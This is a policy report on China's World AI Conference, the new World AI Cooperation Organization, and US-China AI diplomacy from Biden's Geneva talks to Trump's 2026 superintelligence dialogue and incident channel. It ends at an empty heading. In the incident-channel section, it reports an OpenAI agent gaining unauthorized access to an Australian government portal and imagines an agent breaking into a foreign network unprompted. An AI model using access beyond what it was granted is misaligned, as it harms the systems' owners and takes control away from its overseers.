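# US government positions on China's World AI Conference and its bid to lead AI governance

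## What has China built through the World AI Conference?

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a yearly trade fair and meeting in Shanghai on AI governance, the rules and institutions governments use to manage artificial intelligence. Chinese ministries and the Shanghai city government have run it since 2018, and in July 2026 China founded an intergovernmental body there, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States has to decide whether to join such efforts, oppose them or build its own. The choice matters because American and Chinese companies make most of the world's strongest AI models, so international rules that left out either country would miss a large share of them.

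### From trade fair to governance forum

The conference grew out of industrial policy. In 2017 the Chinese government published its first national AI strategy, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai's officials wrote a local version within months, and the first WAIC opened in September 2018. In the city's next AI plan, for 2019 to 2021, officials treated the conference as a way to attract companies and researchers from abroad, according to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), a history of the event for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute.

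Xi Jinping, China's president, did not attend the first conference in 2018, but he raised governance in a letter to the organizers. He wrote that AI would raise new issues in law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries would have to work on them together. For some years, the conference's famous guests got more attention than governance. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, debated Elon Musk on stage in 2019, and later speakers included Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer.

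In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, at the Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme. Under one of these principles, states should "respect other countries' national sovereignty" when they supply AI products and services abroad, as The Next Web noted in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. China then used WAIC to turn the principles into documents. The July 2024 conference issued the Shanghai Declaration, which covers promoting AI development, maintaining safety, developing a governance system, strengthening public participation and literacy, and improving quality of life. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. Basu (2026), in *China’s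 Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, found the proposal for the organization "light on logistical and administrative details".

China was also working through the United Nations during this period. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build their capacity to use AI. Basu reports that the group behind it, co-chaired by China and Zambia, has eighty members, counting both countries and UN bodies. In its 2025 plan, China calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. China therefore had an audience of developing countries and a record of consensus votes before it asked anyone to join a new organization.

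Xi attended the conference in person for the first time in July 2026. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, along with 432 foreign guest speakers. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, all spoke. Thome notes, however, that none of the prominent Western technologists and former officials of earlier years attended. The event still attracts many foreigners, but its most prominent guests are now Asian heads of government rather than American executives.

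Thome also cites the conference's reported online audience, which rose from about 253 million viewers in 2020 to more than 2 billion in 2024, as a sign that China's pitch "appears to be paying off". This is weak evidence, because the figures come from the organizers and a large online audience is a poor measure of whether governments accept Chinese ideas on governance.

### The founding agreement

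Nothing WAIC issued before 2026 created legal duties. Declarations like the Shanghai one record what their supporters intend. They don't need ratification, no court or committee enforces them, and they come with no staff or budget. An agreement that creates an organization, by contrast, is a treaty. Governments sign it, and each then confirms its consent through its own legal procedure. The resulting body has its own legal existence, so it can employ people, hold meetings and continue after its founding leaders leave office. The duties in such a treaty may still be light. Official summaries of the WAICO agreement mention no limit on the AI systems that members may build or use, so a country could apparently join without changing any of its AI policies.

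On 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and signed the agreement establishing WAICO. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization with its seat in Shanghai. The ministry says WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". Most of its summary is similarly general.

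Russian and regional accounts are more concrete. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI products from different suppliers work together, and supporting open-source software. Standards matter most commercially, because companies whose products already meet a common standard can sell in every market that adopts it.

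It is unclear how WAICO relates to the UN. Its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing, but it is not a UN agency. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) cites the Chinese business outlet Caixin, which described a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". The day after the signing, a Chinese reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about WAICO's relationship to the UN. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), Lin replied that China was committed to advancing AI governance "under the UN framework" and supported several UN agreements, but he described no formal link between WAICO and the UN.

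The question matters because the UN has AI bodies of its own. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution setting the terms for an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments on AI governance (UN General Assembly, 2025). The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, the same month as the signing in Shanghai. Two months before WAICO's founding, Basu expected China to use the new organization to reach a preliminary consensus among friendly governments, then bring that consensus to the UN as a coordinated position. The forecast is plausible, but WAICO has not yet done enough for anyone to check it.

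The official summaries leave out most of what a government would want to know before joining, including WAICO's governing organs, how members vote, who pays, what conditions a new member has to meet, and how many ratifications the treaty needs before it takes effect. Beijing Daily published the one-sentence ratification decision by China's legislature, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), without the treaty text. These gaps make it hard to judge how much control China would have. The summaries are consistent with an organization in which every member has one vote and the secretariat answers to an elected council, but also with one in which the host country appoints the leadership and covers the costs.

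### Who has joined

The 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and the eastern half of Europe. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, counts ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. These add up to 28. The 29th may be China, which Xinhua, the state news agency, includes among the founders in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

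China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) that eight more governments signed at the end of July.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 countries, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | 12 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
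| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

None of the G7 advanced economies (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) is among the named signatories. The list includes US adversaries Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, but also Brazil and Indonesia, two of the largest democracies in the developing world.

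By August, 38 countries had signed, according to The Next Web, which cited the South China Morning Post. The total was the same on 9 November, when a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that 38 countries had become founding members, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Beijing evidently counts the later signatories as founders too. The total therefore grew within about a month of the ceremony, then stayed the same for at least the next three months.

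Signing is also only the first step. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and the spokesman said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026). The Russian decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. This suggests that Beijing keeps the official record of who has joined, as the UN secretary-general does for many global treaties. The Next Web wrote in August that WAICO had set up its secretariat in Shanghai, but three months later the Chinese spokesman was still talking about preparatory work and getting the organization into operation.

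### What China offers, and what it objects to

China appeals to prospective members with practical help and a claim about fairness. In his speech at WAIC, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised to set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. These pledges are specific enough to check easily later, but they are not large, with the training offer averaging 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

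The fairness argument is that a few rich countries and companies should not decide the future of AI by themselves. Xi called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Guterres made much the same argument from the same stage, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He also described WAICO as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI. Whatever China's motives are, the fairness argument is a serious one for a government with no AI industry and no seat in the G7.

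Chinese models may be a stronger attraction than either. Many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the system on their own machines without paying the developer or asking permission. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models they keep on their own servers. The Associated Press reported in *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (ABC News, 2026) that users around the world, especially in developing countries, see the Chinese models as appealing and often cheaper. The Next Web cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, that show three billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's Qwen family, compared with 418 million during 2026 for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama. Downloads overstate use, because one developer or automated script can account for thousands of them, but the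 gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

Open weights also bear on China's main grievance, which is about export controls, chiefly American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Xi did not name the United States at WAIC, but he urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and putting one's own security above that of others. The Associated Press called this a longstanding Chinese complaint. Washington says the restrictions are a legitimate security measure because the chips have military uses. Chip controls can slow the training of Chinese models, but they do little to stop a ministry or start-up in a third country from downloading one, provided it has hardware to run it on.

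Outside analysts tend to see these efforts as part of a larger project. Thome reads the 2026 conference as a pitch for "an alternative, non-Western global order", aimed mainly at the Global South, with China's technology companies as proof that the offer is real. Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants international norms to reflect that. He says it uses training programmes and cheap infrastructure to build the influence that makes those norms respectable. He also worries that a Chinese company's model might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. He does not consider the ambition unique to China, and writes that the United States shaped the rules of the early internet to suit its own values and companies.

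These readings draw on Chinese strategy documents and China's past conduct in internet diplomacy, since WAICO has produced almost nothing to analyse. Basu also doubted that the project was working, writing in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars but had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed. Two months later 29 governments signed the WAICO agreement, so that last claim is out of date. His broader point, that these countries prefer to deal with several powers at once and are wary of adopting anyone's ideology, has held up better. Some of WAICO's members have also signed up to Pax Silica, a non-binding US-led coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models.

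## How did the Biden administration deal with China on AI governance?

From 2023 until January 2025, the Biden administration talked to China about the risks of AI while restricting its access to the chips that the most advanced systems need. American officials considered these policies compatible. They wanted the talks to reduce the danger of accidents and misuse, and the export controls to stop China using American technology against the United States and its allies. Chinese officials saw the controls as an attempt to hold their country back, and raised the issue at meetings that Washington had intended to be about safety.

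In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules a year later, and they stayed in force throughout the diplomacy that followed.

### From Bletchley to Woodside

In November 2023 the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI safety that Britain published at a summit it was hosting. Washington did so even though it had tightened the chip controls two weeks earlier. James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they recognized a shared consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, and the need for joint action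 on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House's summary, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. This statement led to the later talks. Biden also told Xi that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technology from being used against its own security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment". The leaders left the enforcement of export controls to separate consultations between officials.

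Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that he thought Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely believed the two countries had to cooperate on AI. But he said they felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

### The Geneva talks

The talks took place six months later, on 14 May 2024, when about nine officials from each side met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). American officials had played down the meeting beforehand, telling reporters that it would not focus on "any particular deliverables", as Breaking Defense reported in *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024). An unnamed senior official had also ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on frontier AI, according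 to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters story carried by CNBC Africa. The official said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", which meant that the US would not bargain over China's main grievance.

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra handled technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter's translation of the Chinese readout. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

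After the talks, each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the United States raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China), and affirmed the need for open lines of communication on AI risk. The Chinese government's English account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), does not mention misuse by China. It says China objected to American "restrictions and repression" in AI, called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology, and offered to help form global standards. The White House statement mentions neither the UN nor China's objection.

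Washington wanted a bilateral conversation about specific dangers, while Beijing also used the Geneva meeting to promote the global governance programme it was developing through WAIC and the UN. The Chinese account calls it the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implies that more would follow, but the White House called it "talks" and announced no further round.

People who attended gave a more critical account than either readout. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, which seems inconsistent with what officials had told reporters beforehand. They said the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Beijing tends to regard any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". He also thought Chinese officials found the idea of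 humans losing control of AI rather abstract, because their own companies were concentrating on practical uses. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that China was as uninterested in the most advanced systems, or as ignorant of their risks, as it claimed. He thought China was behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice.

Outside analysts disagree about how much technical expertise the US brought to the Geneva talks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give much the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*,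 written for the Brookings Institution. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" at Geneva and blames both governments for relying on generalists.

The published lists of agencies give some support to the Asia Society. Three of the six Chinese bodies were responsible for science, industry or internet regulation. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and only the Commerce Department had an institute for testing AI models. But the lists can't settle the matter because they don't show who spoke or what they knew.

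The second round of talks never took place under Biden. Sullivan and Wang met near Beijing in late August 2024 and agreed to hold it "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese account reproduced in English in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. The next day Sullivan and Xi discussed carrying out the Woodside commitments, including those on AI safety, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai write in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) that the second round did not go ahead as planned after Donald Trump returned to office. The change of government is only part of the explanation, since Biden still had almost five months left when Sullivan went to Beijing.

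The Asia Society also attributes the channel's lapse to its reliance on diplomats and White House staff, who left when the administration changed. No agency with technical expertise and authority over frontier models was responsible for the channel.

### Two UN resolutions and the Lima statement

Cooperation was easier at the United Nations, where the texts were more general. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. It adopted China's resolution on capacity-building, also non-binding, in July. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) reports that more than 140 countries co-sponsored the Chinese text. The United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions, as both governments confirmed in their readouts of the presidents' next meeting.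 Co-sponsoring a draft is a stronger sign of support than letting it pass without a vote.

The Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution in the same month that WAIC issued its Shanghai Declaration, but American support for the resolution is not evidence of support for the declaration. The White House did not mention WAIC in its readouts from Woodside, Geneva or the presidents' next meeting, so those readouts do not show what it thought of the conference.

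Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election victory. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they recognized a need for humans to stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese readout is almost identical on this point. Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never said this together before. He described a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

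The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, leaving both countries free to use AI in early warning, intelligence analysis or the planning of strikes. Each readout records only that both leaders recognized the need for human control, although Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the presidents signed an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already preferred to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, so they had to negotiate only when and how to say so.

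However, there is some evidence that China's public position had changed. At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter pointed out that Beijing had recently refused to endorse a Seoul meeting's text ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain the change, but noted that the two governments had reached no such agreement at Woodside a year earlier.

The American and Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting differed more on the rest of AI policy. The White House said the leaders had affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve safety, and had stressed caution in developing military AI. The Chinese account, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* sets beside the American one, included none of this. It recorded support for international cooperation and "AI for good and for all". Even at the high point of the relationship on AI, Beijing was reluctant to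 say publicly that it shared Washington's concern about safety.

### Chips and safety institutes

Biden's officials called their approach to technology "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few sensitive products and normal trade in the rest. Sullivan defended it in Lima, saying the controls covered "a very small fraction" of trade with China and applied to high-end chips and chipmaking equipment with national security uses. Xi criticized the approach, saying that "small yard, high fences" was not how a major country should behave. He also complained that countries were overstretching the idea of national security, and repeated the complaint at WAIC in 2026.

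According to Werbach, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, the Biden administration saw AI as a race that a country could lead but might never finish. In his view, it therefore made sense for Washington to protect America's lead while also working on dangers that neither the United States nor China could handle alone, as long as it didn't trade one aim for the other. According to Singer, the administration rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, under which the United States would have eased controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

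The argument is coherent, but the controls eventually covered much more than a "small yard" of technologies. Werbach says they were meant to delay China's frontier AI as far as possible, a broader aim than keeping chips out of weapons. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. Okolo explains that most developing countries fell into a middle tier with quotas and licences, while embargoed and sanctioned countries faced near-total bans on advanced hardware and model weights. China was in that last group.

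The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Until then, it gave many of the governments that China was courting their own reason to resent American controls, which made Beijing's complaint about unequal access more persuasive outside China.

The administration also built a safety forum without China. In November 2024, the month of the Lima meeting, the US-led International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work on shared research and better methods for testing advanced models. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that its first members did not include China, but they do not say why. One practical difficulty was that China did not set up its own counterpart to these institutes until 2025, as Werbach notes. Even so, the Americans now had a permanent forum, without Chinese officials, for the technical work they had wanted to discuss in Geneva.

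### Did engagement achieve anything?

Critics can point to how little the talks produced. Singer writes that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, calls the outcomes modest and names the nuclear statement as the main advance. Neither government accepted a limit on its models, agreed on how to test them or set up a procedure for reporting accidents.

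Defenders reply that a first meeting has value even without an agreement. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from a Singaporean school of international studies, called Geneva an important precedent and suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a topic for later talks. Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents issued a statement on that topic. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Lima was "a breaking of the seal" and proved the two countries could agree on something about AI.

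Another argument for talks is that they can be useful even without an agreement. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its failures and weaknesses. Chow (2026) reported her remarks in the South China Morning Post article *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. She was speaking about a new round of talks, but the same reasoning applies to the Geneva talks.

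The Lima statement is better evidence for engagement than the claim that it kept a channel open, because the channel closed after one meeting. In the statement, China said jointly with the United States something close to what it had just declined to endorse in Seoul, although nothing in the public record proves that the Geneva meeting led to this. The United States also gave up little. Some in Washington fear that China uses such talks to win concessions, citing its entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity negotiations, but the United States kept its chip controls and later extended them.

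In Lima, Sullivan said Biden's team would urge its successors to keep the controls, and he later recalled advising them to take up the AI dialogue as well. By his account, they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

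## What does the Trump administration reject, and what will it discuss with China?

The Trump administration rejects the idea that international bodies should set rules for AI, and it set out its objections in July 2025. In May 2026, it agreed to discuss the technology's dangers directly with China. These positions are compatible as long as the talks impose no binding limits, and so far they have imposed none.

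### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In its summary of the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration writes that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that winning will bring prosperity and security. According to Werbach, Biden's officials thought the race might never end, while Trump's expect someone to win it. A government that expects a winner has less reason to accept rules that would also bind it, because it might lose its lead by following them.

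The plan has three "pillars": faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The main aim of the third is to get other countries to use American technology. The administration wants groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, software and applications. The Commerce Department would choose among the proposals, and government lenders and trade agencies would help close the deals. The administration reasons that countries unable to buy American AI will buy a rival's and come to depend on it. It hopes to turn America's current lead into "an enduring global alliance".

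The same pillar is meant to keep the technology from adversaries. It proposes checking the location of advanced chips to catch smuggling, and extending export controls to more of the parts used in chipmaking machines. It also calls for allies to adopt similar controls, and suggests using tariffs and American export law against those that sell China what American companies can't.

International governance takes up only a short passage, under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The administration says it supports "likeminded nations working together" on AI, but complains that too many existing efforts have called for "burdensome regulations", promoted "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", or been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards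 but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* quotes these three complaints. Only the last is about China. The bodies named in the passage include the G7, which China doesn't belong to, so much of the criticism is aimed at America's own allies.

The plan instructs the State and Commerce Departments to use the country's position in these bodies to argue for approaches that favour innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. According to Nextgov, however, Trump has directed officials to withdraw from several global bodies and cut funding for others. Any withdrawal from a body that works on AI would make the plan's instruction harder to carry out.

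### China's plan, three days later

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at WAIC on 26 July. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, noted in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) that it came "a few days after" the American plan. Both dates have ordinary explanations, although the timing makes the Chinese plan look like a reply. In January 2025 Trump had given his staff 180 days to produce a plan, which set a deadline of 22 July, and the conference was already scheduled. Beijing could hardly have drafted and approved thirteen points in three days. There is no public evidence that either government planned to publish near the other, though either may have been glad to.

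The Chinese government describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, English text, 2025). It ties the plan to promises that UN members made in the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact (*Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)*, Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025).

| | US AI Action Plan | China's Global AI Governance Action Plan |
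|---|---|---|
| Purpose of cooperation | Build an alliance around American AI and keep the technology from adversaries | Share the benefits of AI widely and manage its risks together |
| Role of international bodies | Places to argue against heavy regulation and Chinese influence | The UN is the "main channel", and international standards bodies also have a role |
| Open models | Encourage them, so that American models become the ones the world uses | Encourage open-source communities across borders, to lower costs and widen access |
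| Offer to other countries | Packages of American technology for countries that join the alliance | Help with infrastructure, training and data, especially for developing countries |

The two governments differ most on international bodies. China considers the UN the right place to govern AI because nearly every country is a member. The Trump administration sees that broad membership as a drawback because it gives rivals and regulators a say over American companies.

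The American and Chinese plans are closer in purpose than their wording suggests. Like the United States, China gains when foreign ministries and start-ups build on its models, and it wants to help write technical standards. The American plan is more open about seeking national advantage. China asks less of its partners, who do not have to join an alliance or copy its export controls. But its plan promises help without specifying amounts, and Xi did not give numbers for the training offer until 2026.

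The American and Chinese governments largely agree on open-weight models. Both want developers to release them, since this lets small companies and public bodies use AI without depending on one supplier. American officials add that open models have strategic value because they could become global standards, so the two countries also compete over them. The American plan has the Commerce Department test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The two countries' plans also overlap on energy supply, better data and testing models for risks. Governments can do most of these things at home, which may be why they cause little friction.

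### From Paris to New Delhi

The administration had shown its dislike of global AI texts before it wrote the plan. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to support the final declaration of an AI summit in Paris, though China endorsed it. *AI Action Summit*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, describes the declaration's measures as vague and hard to enforce, so the United States was refusing a text that would have required very little of it. One reason to refuse even a weak text is that governments often cite non-binding principles when they later write binding rules.

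Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He was still open to international rules that helped the technology grow and did not strangle it.

The AI Action Plan complained in July 2025 about "too many" of the existing international efforts to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser and one of the officials who signed the plan, has since rejected the whole idea. He told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the message at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

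Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was less absolute in June 2026. He told an event at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, that the administration "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov reports that he saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He spoke of identifying "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination", and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

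Helberg was speaking about partners in general and not announcing a policy towards China, but his remarks help to explain how an administration that opposes global governance could agree to talks with Beijing. When governments coordinate against a particular threat, each stays in charge of its own companies. They might lose some of that control to a body with the power to set rules.

### How the talks with China began

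Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft orders, farm exports, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

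Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also disclosed the plan. He told CNBC that the two countries would seek "best practices" in the talks to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. He called the two countries "AI superpowers" but said the United States was "the undisputed leader". The White House never publicly explained why its fact sheet omitted the AI talks. The fact sheet is mainly a list of trade gains, so the White House may have left the talks out because they had no result to report.

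Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminal groups fits awkwardly with both governments' support for open models, because a group can download an open-weight model without having to steal it. Best practices could still keep the most dangerous systems closed or make them harder to misuse. But if the governments pursue this aim, they will eventually have to discuss which models developers should release. MacCarthy and Schonander advise them to leave open-source policy out of the talks, along with export controls and Chinese access to American models. They want a modest exchange on technical risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. That would be easier to sustain, but it would exclude open release, one of the main ways dangerous models could spread.

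Reuters reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). They would be the first AI talks between the two governments under Trump. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after the 2026 WAIC. But the presidents had agreed to talk in May, two months before the conference and the founding of WAICO, so events in Shanghai could at most have made Washington keener to go ahead.

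Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on the weekend before the summit and called their discussions "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (ed. Zhang, 2026), describes the exchanges on AI as part of wider consultations on the economy and trade.

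This was a change from Geneva in 2024, where the White House's security staff and the State Department led the US side. The channel now has a cabinet member, Bessent, who also runs the main economic negotiation with China. However, discussing AI safety alongside tariffs makes it harder to keep bargaining over export controls out of the talks. The Treasury also has no particular expertise in testing AI models, so it will need help from other agencies.

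### What the governments agreed in Washington

Late on 25 September, after Xi's three-day visit, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announces a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, as the International Business Times' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

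The texts differ in two small ways. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by" November 2026, while the Chinese text has "in" November and uses "AI" throughout. Trump had announced three days earlier that his administration would call the technology "super intelligence". The White House said both countries had agreed to the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects" Washington's choice. Despite the name, the talks cover AI in general, not just systems that surpass humans.

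The incident channel is the more practical of the two commitments, and some commentators compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Its purpose would be to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese network without instructions from anyone, a quick warning could help Beijing contain it and might prevent retaliation. Such a break-in is plausible, since an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal that June.

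However, Berkowitz points out that the announcement does not specify which incidents are serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. These questions were still open in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold, a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing failure and still claim to be honouring the agreement.

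CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

### Did Trump contradict the agreement?

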